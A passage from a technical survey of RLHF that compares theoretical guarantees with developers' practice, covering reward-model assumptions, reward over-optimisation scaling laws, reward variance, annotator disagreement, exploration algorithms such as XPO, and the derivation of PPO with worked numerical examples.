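
Li and colleagues also assume that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. This requires at least as many features as possible responses, so a model with 4,096 features could have at most 4,096 possible responses to a prompt. Their simulations use 24 and 32 dimensions. They caution that bounds for linear rewards may not capture risks from complex, nonlinear preferences, and that people who rely on such bounds in safety-critical settings could underestimate alignment errors.

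### The rewards that developers use

Fitting a neural reward model such as InstructGPT's changes every layer of the network, which violates the assumption of fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term for the departure from linearity that doesn't shrink with more comparisons, and they leave open how to remove that term. Realizability is doubtful for the reasons already given, and the Bradley–Terry assumption fails when annotators disagree systematically. The reward does stay fixed while the policy trains, until the developer refits the reward model, as Meta did in each of Llama 3's six rounds.

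For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek dropped this kind of reward model and had the policy itself judge responses to tasks that are hard to check. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this generative reward model generates reasoning about a response, guided by a rubric, before scoring it, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the network jointly to judge and respond. DeepSeek says this design gives robust scores with only a small set of human annotations, but its description of the judge includes no measurements to support that.

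A judge that trains along with the policy violates the assumption of a fixed reward, on which the definition of regret depends. If scores depend on the policy, the formula for the optimal policy describes any policy that is optimal for the scores it produces itself. There may be several such policies, and the formula doesn't identify the best one. For example, suppose a prompt has two equally good stories, the reference policy writes each half the time, and β = 1. The judge is biased towards familiar text and scores each story at three times the policy's current probability of writing it. If every round moves to the exact optimum for the current scores, the slightest initial lean towards either story grows until the policy writes that story 93% of the time. The bias in this example is extreme, and DeepSeek's judge may have nothing like it, but a theorem about a fixed reward can't rule it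 out.

Verifiers avoid most of these problems. A test suite doesn't change during training, and since nobody fits it to human choices, there is no estimation error to bound. Verifiers also match Li and colleagues' assumption that the true reward is available, provided that the check captures what the developer wants. It may not, because a program can pass all its tests and fail on other inputs. Linearity is still implausible, because it would mean that a weighted sum of the pretrained features could determine whether any program passes, making it unnecessary to run the tests.

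| Reward | Fixed features | Realizability | Bradley–Terry choices | Reward fixed while the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural reward model | Fails: every layer trains | Doubtful | Fails if annotators disagree | Holds within a round |
| DeepSeek-V4's judge | Fails: the judge is the policy | Unknown | Plays no known role | Fails |
| Verifier | Irrelevant: nothing to fit | Holds if the check matches the goal | Irrelevant | Holds |

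### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains for too long on an imperfect reward model. Because human labels were too expensive, they used InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used PPO to train a policy on a proxy and tracked the score from the original model, which they called the gold score.

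The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the initial policy, the gain in gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. By this formula, the whole gain has disappeared once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and its relatives.

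Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never drop. Since it does drop, some of the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point, as in the example of the four responses.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a KL penalty can replace pessimism. A pessimistic learner should get more true reward than a non-pessimistic one at the same distance from the reference policy. In these experiments, the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

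More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. They first prove a ceiling. Suppose that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and that the choice of pairs to compare uses no information about their rewards. Then a policy within KL divergence $K$ of the reference can raise the average reward by at most

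$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling applies however the learner uses the comparisons. With $p = 1$, a million comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations, and a billion allow 6.5. Unlike the two bounds above, this one is informative at realistic sizes, but it only limits what training can achieve and doesn't promise any improvement. It also implies that, with a million comparisons, moving beyond a KL divergence of about 14.5 can't raise the ceiling further.

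In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues got more comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the growth may therefore come from the variety of prompts. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one.

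The four curves they compared don't include the one a linear reward would predict, in which the gain levels off and the remaining loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. With a linear reward, each comparison helps score every response, whereas with independent rewards, as in the proof of the ceiling, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Neural reward models presumably lie somewhere in between, and a test that included the linear-reward curve could help show where.

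### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The theorem about pessimism assumes that the learner finds the policy with the highest pessimistic reward. A developer has to search for that policy by gradient steps, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate reward model can make the search very slow.

Benchmarks usually grade reward models on accuracy, the share of response pairs that they rank correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects the policy gradient. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average updates for the three frog stories were −0.30, +0.15 and +0.15. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 give the same ranking but updates a hundred times smaller. Multiplying all scores by 100 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help a reward model whose only large score gaps are between responses that the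 policy almost never writes.

Razin and colleagues therefore study reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes a minimum time proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem covers policies that generate text token by token, as language models do, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

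For tabular policies, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model can do well if it scores a good response far above the rest. Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may barely improve another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward itself.

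The same theorem applies to verifiers, so a policy can learn very little from an entirely correct check on hard tasks. If the policy passes with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a task the policy solves half the time but only about 0.001 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

### Annotators who disagree

Even unlimited data and perfect optimisation don't guarantee a good policy if people want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response $y$. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the user chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(y_1)-u(y_2)))$, where a larger $k$ makes choices more predictable. RLHF then fits a single reward to all users' choices.

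Suppose $k = 5$ and a prompt has two possible answers. For 30% of users, the first answer has a utility of 1 and the second has a utility of 0. For the other 70%, the first has a utility of 0 and the second has a utility of 0.2. The first answer is better on average, with a mean utility of 0.30 against 0.14. The minority chooses it 99% of the time, but the majority chooses the second answer 73% of the time, so the second wins 51% of all comparisons. The fitted reward therefore ranks the second answer higher, and a policy that maximises this reward always gives the answer that is worse on average. More data would only make this ranking more certain. The minority's preference is five times as strong, but the difference hardly shows in the data because choice probabilities cannot exceed 100%.

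Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. If each user provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

At $k = 5$ this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the achievable utility. Without a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is at least about $k$ and at most of order $k^2$. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in $k$, or be unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

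Nash learning from human feedback does much better in the worst case. It treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response users prefer, and selects a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. Its distortion stays at about $k/2$, essentially the best possible, with or without the KL constraint. None of the recipes from 2022 to 2026 in the table above lists it.

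How much utility deployed models lose depends on how strongly users disagree, so worst-case ratios don't measure it. Pooled comparisons can't fully show how strongly users disagree if each user provides only one comparison. Replacing the reward model with a judge doesn't resolve this disagreement, because whoever writes the rubric must still decide which of the two answers is better.

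## Exploration: value-based algorithms in theory, plain sampling in practice

Comparisons can leave gaps in what a reward model learns, as the example with responses P, Q, R and S showed. A learner with a fixed dataset has to be cautious about these gaps, but an online learner can fill them because it chooses what to generate next. In most theoretical work, the learner deliberately tries responses whose value is uncertain. In practice, developers mostly let the current policy write responses and train on whatever it produces. None of the 2022 to 2026 recipes in the table above lists a bonus for uncertain responses.

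### Optimism

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes optimism, the usual principle for exploration. The learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that is consistent with its data so far. It then gets either a high reward, if that view is right, or data that correct the view.

Suppose a learner estimates the reward of one frog story at 0.6 ± 0.05 and of another at 0.4 ± 0.5. It would write the first story if it compared only the estimates. An optimistic learner compares the upper limits, 0.65 and 0.9, and writes the second.

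Theorists implement optimism with bonuses or confidence sets. A bonus is an amount added to an action's estimated value, larger for actions the learner knows less about. A confidence set contains every reward or value function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and the learner acts as if the function with the highest achievable reward were correct. Confidence sets work for any class of functions, but searching them is computationally intractable in general.

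### A tabular algorithm, step by step

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) traces RLHF theory back to tabular MDPs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) gives a tabular algorithm that needs no reward model. The algorithm settles the last decision of an episode first and then works backwards. For a language model, the last decision is the choice of the final token.

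1. To reach the states it wants to study, the learner takes the action with the highest exploration score at each earlier step. The scores start at 1 and fall with repeated visits, so neglected actions get their turn.
2. In the state it reaches, the learner picks a candidate action that could still be the best one, meaning that the upper limit on its win rate is at least 50% against every alternative. As the rival, it picks the action with the highest upper limit on its chance of beating the candidate.
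3. The learner generates a batch of endings with each of the two actions, and a person says which batch is better on average.
4. Once the lower limit on an action's win rate is at least 50% against every alternative, the learner settles on that action. When it has settled every state at this step, it moves one step back.

The confidence limits on a win rate lie $\sqrt{\iota/N}$ above and below it, where $N$ is the number of comparisons between the two actions and $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the problem. If $\iota$ is 4, it takes 400 comparisons to show conclusively that an action with a 60% win rate is better than its rival, and 40,000 if the win rate is 51%.

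*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) reduces RLHF to ordinary reinforcement learning by turning comparisons into numerical rewards. If people repeatedly compare a new trajectory (the states and actions of one episode) with one fixed trajectory, the Bradley–Terry model converts the win rate into a difference in reward. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn from these differences.

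According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, Q-learning, a standard value-based method, needs about the same order of magnitude of samples whether it uses this reduction or true rewards. By that measure, learning from preferences is hardly more difficult than learning from rewards. But Xie and colleagues consider the reduction infeasible to implement faithfully with general function classes, which include language models.

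### Tabular bounds at the scale of text

The number of samples that a tabular algorithm needs depends on the numbers of states $S$, actions $A$ and steps $H$, and on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, $A$ is $10^5$, $H$ is 100, and a single prompt leads to about $10^{495}$ states, one for each possible beginning of an answer. The table applies the formulas that Zhang and colleagues list, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and without constants and logarithms. It includes PEPS, a tabular algorithm that Xu and colleagues published in 2020.

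| Algorithm | Samples needed | For one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with Wang, Liu and Jin's reduction | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{510}$ |
| PEPS | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + S^4H^3/\varepsilon$ | $10^{1987}$ |
| Zhang and colleagues' algorithm | At least $H^3SA^3$ | At least $10^{516}$ |

The bound on the number of samples for tabular Q-learning is 16 trillion even for two-token answers, while InstructGPT's contractors supplied at most 1.2 million comparisons. A tighter bound wouldn't make the algorithm practical, because a tabular learner can't generalise from one response to another and there are $10^{500}$ possible full-length responses.

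### Policy gradients with a bonus

In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024), Du, Winnicki and colleagues observed that most theoretical studies considered value-based algorithms or a given dataset, while applications such as ChatGPT often used policy optimisation. Research on value-based algorithms has continued since.

Feng and Fu's algorithm is a recent example. It uses Thompson sampling: it draws a value function at random, favouring those that fit the comparisons well, and acts as if it were true. Its regret bound grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and also depends on a constant that is large if a single comparison can reveal little about the rewards. For the Bradley–Terry model, this constant must be at least 4 by Feng and Fu's own definition, not 2 as they state, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds a quarter. If rewards can differ by 10, the constant is about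 22,000, as in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. If each response gets a single score between 0 and 1, it is only about 5.

Du and colleagues' own algorithm, PG-RLHF, combines a policy gradient with a bonus. To decide which actions deserve the bonus, it keeps a covariance matrix of the features $\phi$ that its policies have visited. In simplified form, the matrix and the uncertainty of an action with features $\phi$ are

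$$\Sigma = \zeta I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad u(\phi) = \phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$$

where $\zeta$ is a small positive number. With $\zeta = 1$, after 99 visits to the features (1, 0) and one visit to (0, 1), the uncertainty is 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second. An untried response with features (1, 0) also has an uncertainty of 0.01, so the learner doesn't need to try every response.

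In each phase, the algorithm adds the latest policy's features to the matrix and collects comparisons between trajectories from its earlier policies and trajectories from a fixed baseline policy. It then fits a linear reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. Finally, it makes $T$ policy updates using the fitted reward plus a bonus for every action whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The updates follow the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

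People supply comparisons only once per phase, so they make up roughly $1/T$ of all samples. Du and colleagues suggest this explains why RLHF needs so little human feedback. In their test on a toy problem with 22 states and 5 actions, the algorithm did about as well as a similar one that received the true rewards. With $T = 200$, it used 75,000 comparisons and about 30 million trajectories, a ratio of 0.25%. That is still about 680 comparisons for each of the 110 state-action pairs.

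The proof assumes that, in every direction of feature space, the average squared difference between the features of the learner's trajectories and those of the baseline policy is at least a fixed fraction of the baseline's own average squared features. Otherwise, the comparisons would provide too little information. For example, if the baseline always wrote the same frog story and the learner learned to write it too, every difference would be zero and the assumption would fail. InstructGPT's training had no such baseline policy.

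The theorem's sample count is polynomial in several quantities, but one of them, the same worst-case constant for comparisons between very different rewards, grows exponentially with trajectory length. In the toy problem this constant is about $10^{20}$, ignoring logarithms, and the error bound contains its square root as a factor. No policy in that problem can earn more than 1, so the bound is uninformative there, even though the algorithm worked well in the test.

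### Features that move

The covariance matrix is useful only while the features stay fixed, but a language model's features change during training. Suppose frog and toad stories both start with the features (1, 0), and an update gives toad stories the features (0, 1). The old matrix contains only a sum, so it doesn't show how many of the 99 visits were to toad stories. To correct the matrix, a developer would have to run all the earlier responses through the new network after every update. Xie and colleagues argue more generally that bonuses designed for linear models don't suit language models.

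In a version for neural networks, Du and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the features at their initial values. The features then have one component per trainable parameter, so the covariance matrix for a network with 7 billion parameters would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The theorem covers two-layer networks, and its approximation error shrinks with the width $m$ only like $m^{-1/16}$, so halving the error would require a network 65,536 times as wide.

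Du and colleagues' PG-RLHF belongs to the same family of algorithms as PPO, which developers run, but differs from it in several other ways. PG-RLHF starts episodes from states that its earlier policies visited, which a developer could imitate by giving the model the beginning of an old response. In a state with any uncertain action, the policy chooses uniformly among the uncertain actions. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, that would produce gibberish until the data covered most of the feature space. PG-RLHF returns a random mixture of the policies from all phases, not the last policy. It has no KL penalty or clipping, and people must judge new trajectories in every phase.

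### One extra term in online DPO

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, is much closer to practice. It modifies online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a person or model picks the better one, and the policy trains on all the pairs collected so far. XPO adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\,|\,x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is a response sampled from the reference policy for the prompt $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Since training minimises the loss, the term lowers the probability of typical reference responses and raises the probability of other responses. XPO also samples one response in each pair from the reference policy, whereas online DPO samples both from the current policy.

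The formula for the optimal policy shows why the term amounts to optimism. It implies that $\beta\log(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ equals the reward of $y$ minus the best achievable value of the objective. In the example with three frog stories and β = 1, the optimal policy lowers the probability of story A from 60% to 28%. The logarithm of that ratio is −0.77 and A has a reward of 0, so the best achievable value is 0.77. Lowering A's probability further would imply a higher achievable value, so pushing it down corresponds to assuming that better responses exist.

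Xie and colleagues also prove that online DPO can fail without such a push. In their example, a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy rarely writes the better one. With a probability that does not shrink as β falls, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum. That is about six rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01, so the failure is serious only when the penalty is weak enough to let the policy move far from its reference.

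XPO's guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of policies and on coverability, which measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover every policy in the class. It has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose coverability is 2, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model has 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each. If every setting of the parameters counts as a separate policy, the theorem requires about $4 \times 10^{15}$ comparisons for a tolerance of 0.1, even without constants and logarithmic factors in the number of rounds. The theorem also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, but the added term makes the loss non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to be harder to find as β falls.

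The dynamics must also be deterministic. The prompt may be random, but after that each action must lead to exactly one next state. Ordinary text generation satisfies this condition.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds. The model scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, against 24.9 for the same procedure without the extra term, and 29.4 against 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2. They caution that repeating a run with another random seed can change these scores by three or four points, so the test is weak evidence that the term helps.

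### When plain sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues prove a logarithmic regret bound without an exploration bonus. Their algorithm uses its current reward estimates as they are. They call this greedy sampling, although the policy remains random.

The KL penalty makes an exploration bonus unnecessary. The reference policy writes one response in every pair, and the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy writes story C 10% of the time, then 1,000 rounds give about 100 comparisons that include C, even if the learner at first underrates it. At β = 1, the optimal policy can write C at most 27% of the time, so sampling from it would produce C at most about 2.7 times as often as sampling from the reference policy.

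Without optimism, the bound has an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about $10^{43}$ at β = 0.01. This factor is why the theorem does not contradict Xie and colleagues' example, in which online DPO needs exponentially many rounds as β falls. Wu and colleagues simulated greedy and optimistic algorithms with six actions and β = 1. Regret grew at a similar rate for both but was slightly higher for greedy sampling. The extra factor is only 2.7 at that β, so the simulation doesn't test small β, where optimism should matter.

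Kang's constant bound on regret for the top-ranked response also applies to a greedy learner, which draws all the responses it compares from its current policy. The proof requires realizability, a minimum margin for the best response, and exact fits. For pairwise comparisons, the constant contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average. With $B = 1$, the factor is about 3,000 at $\beta = 1$ and $3 \times 10^{69}$ at $\beta = 0.05$.

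The margin condition is also strict because it applies to every reward function in the fitted class, not only the true one. When a reward function changes gradually, one response can't replace another as the best unless the two tie along the way, and the condition rules out ties. So if a developer can move gradually between any two settings of a reward network's parameters, the condition holds only if all the settings agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn about which response is best. The theorem is nontrivial for classes with separate members, such as a finite list of candidate reward functions.

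In Kang's simulation, with six actions and 200 rounds, total regret stopped growing after about 100 rounds. The simulation doesn't meet all of the theorem's assumptions, because the fitted class includes a reward function under which all six actions tie and the optimiser is only approximate. The result suggests that the theorem's conclusion may hold beyond the cases the proof covers, at least in small problems.

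### What the starting model must supply

So far the theorems have counted comparisons. Computation is a separate limit, and a clever exploration bonus may not reduce it. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, cite a lower bound that Foster and colleagues proved in 2025. To find a near-optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, an algorithm needs a number of samples from the model of at least the order of

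$$\min\{C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward and $C$ is the largest factor by which the optimum raises any response's probability over the starting model. In the three-story example, $C$ is about 9.5 at β = 0.25, because story C goes from 10% to 94.6%. The formula for the optimum implies that $C$ never exceeds the exponential term, so with this definition the minimum is always $C$ itself.

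If the optimal policy nearly always produces a response that the starting model produces once in a million attempts, then in the worst case any algorithm needs about a million samples. XPO could then reduce the number of comparisons, but not the number of samples. The bound holds even for policies that are linear in fixed features. Since it describes the worst case, learning could still be faster on tasks with helpful structure.

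This result partly justifies developers' use of plain sampling, which finds good responses if the starting model already writes them occasionally. If the model almost never does, an exploration bonus doesn't remove the computational obstacle in general, and it may be better to improve the starting model first. DeepSeek-R1's short supervised stage before reinforcement learning did this.

### Is the token-level MDP degenerate?

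Wu and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, while Xie and colleagues' theorem also covers token-by-token decisions. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual token-level MDP is degenerate because its state is only the prompt followed by the actions so far, and the reward for the final answer is spread evenly over all tokens. They write that, under these assumptions, training a language model doesn't need the machinery of reinforcement learning.

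Samineni and colleagues support this by simplifying GRPO for rewards of 0 or 1. They drop the KL penalty and assume that clipping never takes effect. All correct responses to a prompt then have the same positive weight, and all incorrect ones have the same negative weight. In a group of eight with two correct responses, the weights are 1.73 and −0.58. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, which they describe as a form of iterated supervised fine-tuning. In their experiments with Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and number puzzles, this kind of fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO.

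The equivalence holds under those assumptions, but it depends partly on what counts as supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning imitates fixed examples. The version that matches GRPO trains on fresh responses from the model and lowers the probability of wrong ones, so it is a policy gradient method with the weights serving as the score $\Psi$. The argument mainly shows that one-shot answers with a single reward form a contextual bandit, so bandit theorems fit GRPO on such tasks better than theorems about general MDPs do. The reduction doesn't cover PPO with a learned value function, which can give tokens different credit.

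Samineni and colleagues also infer that reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities that the pretrained model already has. That doesn't follow from the equivalence, because repeated supervised tuning on a model's own best responses can also take the model far from where it started, as the calculation for six rounds showed. The lower bound on computation supports their conclusion better, because it concerns what the starting model can produce.

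The form of GRPO that Samineni and colleagues analyse divides a response's weight equally among its tokens. A wrong answer with a weight of −1 therefore incurs a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. They conclude that longer responses during training may reflect this incentive rather than better reasoning.

Yuan and Xie also criticise using the full history as the state, but they propose changing the state and keeping reinforcement learning. They give the model a compact description of the current situation, such as the position in a puzzle, instead of the moves that led to it. In one small test, an agent must learn a sequence of ten correct actions, and any mistake sends it back to the start. After nine actions there are 512 possible histories but only ten states. A small network given the state learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one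 given the history had not reached the goal after 800,000.

Training the language model Qwen3-4B on puzzles produced similar differences. On Sokoban, a box-pushing game, accuracy was 76.1% with compact states and 2.5% with histories; on the number puzzle Futoshiki, it was 75.0% and 0.2%; and on Sudoku, 97.1% and 92.3%. The history contains all the information in the state, so the advantage must come from easier learning. These puzzles have an obvious compact state, but it is hard to see what shorter description of a half-written frog story would preserve everything the next sentence depends on.

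### Agents with tools

A bandit algorithm treats a whole run as one action, which can make learning very slow for agents that act over many turns. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions and gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the result, only 0.5% of its runs succeed, so a bandit algorithm would need about 194 runs on average to get one success. An algorithm that could evaluate the decisions separately would find good examples of each one almost immediately.

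Tools also make outcomes partly random. For example, an agent might run one web search that returns a useful page half the time, and receive a reward of 1 with that page and 0 without it. If a theorist treats the whole transcript as the agent's response, the formula for the optimal policy at β = 0.25 gives the useful page a probability of 98%, but the agent can't choose which page comes back. The formula is valid only for the parts of the transcript that the agent writes, so proofs that rely on it for whole responses, such as Wu and colleagues', don't directly apply to agents that use tools.

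XPO has the same limitation. Xie and colleagues believe that the DPO loss is unsuitable for random dynamics without further changes, because the link between probabilities and reward no longer holds for each trajectory. Their theorem could still cover an agent whose tools always give the same result for the same actions, such as a fixed test suite in a controlled environment, but not live web search or conversations with people whose replies vary.

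Yuan and Xie suggest that for a coding agent the state should be the current code together with the latest test or error logs, instead of the sequence of edits. An algorithm could then identify when two sequences of edits led to the same program, and learn from both. Tabular theory handles such states and random transitions, but its bounds depend on the number of possible programs. Without some way to generalise between programs, those bounds are as uninformative for coding agents as they are for 100-token answers.

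## PPO: the analysed algorithm and the running code

The scores of sampled responses show which way to move a policy, but not how far. PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and from which GRPO derives, developed from a theorem about step size. Researchers relaxed the theorem's conditions one after another to get an algorithm that took little computation to run.

### From an improvement bound to a clipped ratio

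A large update is risky because the new policy reaches states that the old one rarely visited. If a model changes how it opens its frog stories, it has to continue openings for which it has few scored examples.

The theorem rates each action by its advantage: the expected reward from taking the action and then following the old policy, minus the expected reward from following the old policy throughout. Let $L(\pi)$ be the old policy's expected reward plus the total advantage of the new policy's actions, computed in the states that the old policy visits. A developer can estimate $L$ from old samples, but it ignores the change in visited states. Kakade and Langford bounded the resulting error in 2002 for policies that mix the old policy with another one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to all policies:

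$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the true expected reward, $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of probability that the update moves between actions in any single state. The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. Both sides are equal for the old policy, so an update that raises the right-hand side also raises the true expected reward, and repeatedly maximising the right-hand side never makes the policy worse.

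The bound can guarantee an improvement only for very small steps. The surrogate can gain at most $2\alpha A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so $\alpha$ must be below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. At γ = 0.99 this means moving less than 0.5% of the probability in every state, and at γ = 0.9999, a horizon of about 10,000 tokens, less than 0.005%. Language model training often uses γ = 1, where the bound's constant is infinite. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for responses of finite length, which limits the shift summed over all tokens of a response.

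TRPO, the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues ran, departs from the theorem in three ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence between successive policies (0.01 in their experiments), because the theorem's penalty made the steps too small. The limit applies to the average divergence across states instead of the maximum. The analysis also ignores errors in the estimated advantages, which Kakade and Langford had accounted for.

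*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later recovered part of the guarantee by bounding how much reward a step can lose when its average KL is limited. With a KL limit of 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a largest expected advantage of 1, the bound is about 1,400, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step.

TRPO also needs second-order calculations, which take a lot of computation for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a clipped objective that ordinary gradient steps can optimise. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping does not define a trust region, a neighbourhood that the update cannot leave, and that a step can end arbitrarily far outside the intended range. It adds that the clipped objective still fits a framework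 called mirror learning, which guarantees steady improvement. But mirror learning assumes that each update finds the exact maximum using exact advantages, while PPO takes a few noisy gradient steps.

### One update, step by step

1. The current policy writes a batch of responses, and the system records the probability of every token. During the update, this policy is the "old" policy.
2. The reward model or verifier scores each response. In InstructGPT's version, each token also incurs its share of the KL penalty.
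3. The value network estimates, at each position, the reward still to come. These estimates turn a single score into an advantage for every token.
4. The system splits the batch into small parts and takes a gradient step on each, usually passing over the whole batch several times. The same steps train the value network to predict the rewards that followed.
5. The system discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

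For the third step, PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this method from the basic policy gradient. The method starts from the temporal-difference error, which is the reward for a token plus the change in the value estimate. A token's advantage is its own error plus all later errors, with an error $k$ tokens later multiplied by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. The table shows the last three tokens of a response with a final reward of 1 and γ = 1.

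| Token | Value estimate before it | Temporal-difference error | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Second from last | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Last | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

At λ = 0 the advantage is the temporal-difference error, so the update discourages the second-from-last token because the value estimate fell after it. At λ = 1 the update encourages that token because the response ended well. Low values of λ reduce noise but rely on the value network being accurate.

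In the fourth step, PPO compares the updated policy with the old one through the probability ratio $\rho$ of each sampled token. The objective for a token with advantage $A$ is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

where the clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues suggest $c = 0.2$. For a token to which the old policy gave a probability of 10%, the objective takes these values:

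| New probability | Ratio | Objective if A = +1 | Objective if A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8, no gradient |
| 11% | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 13% | 1.3 | 1.2, no gradient | −1.3 |

A token's gradient is zero when its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient stays active and can bring it back.

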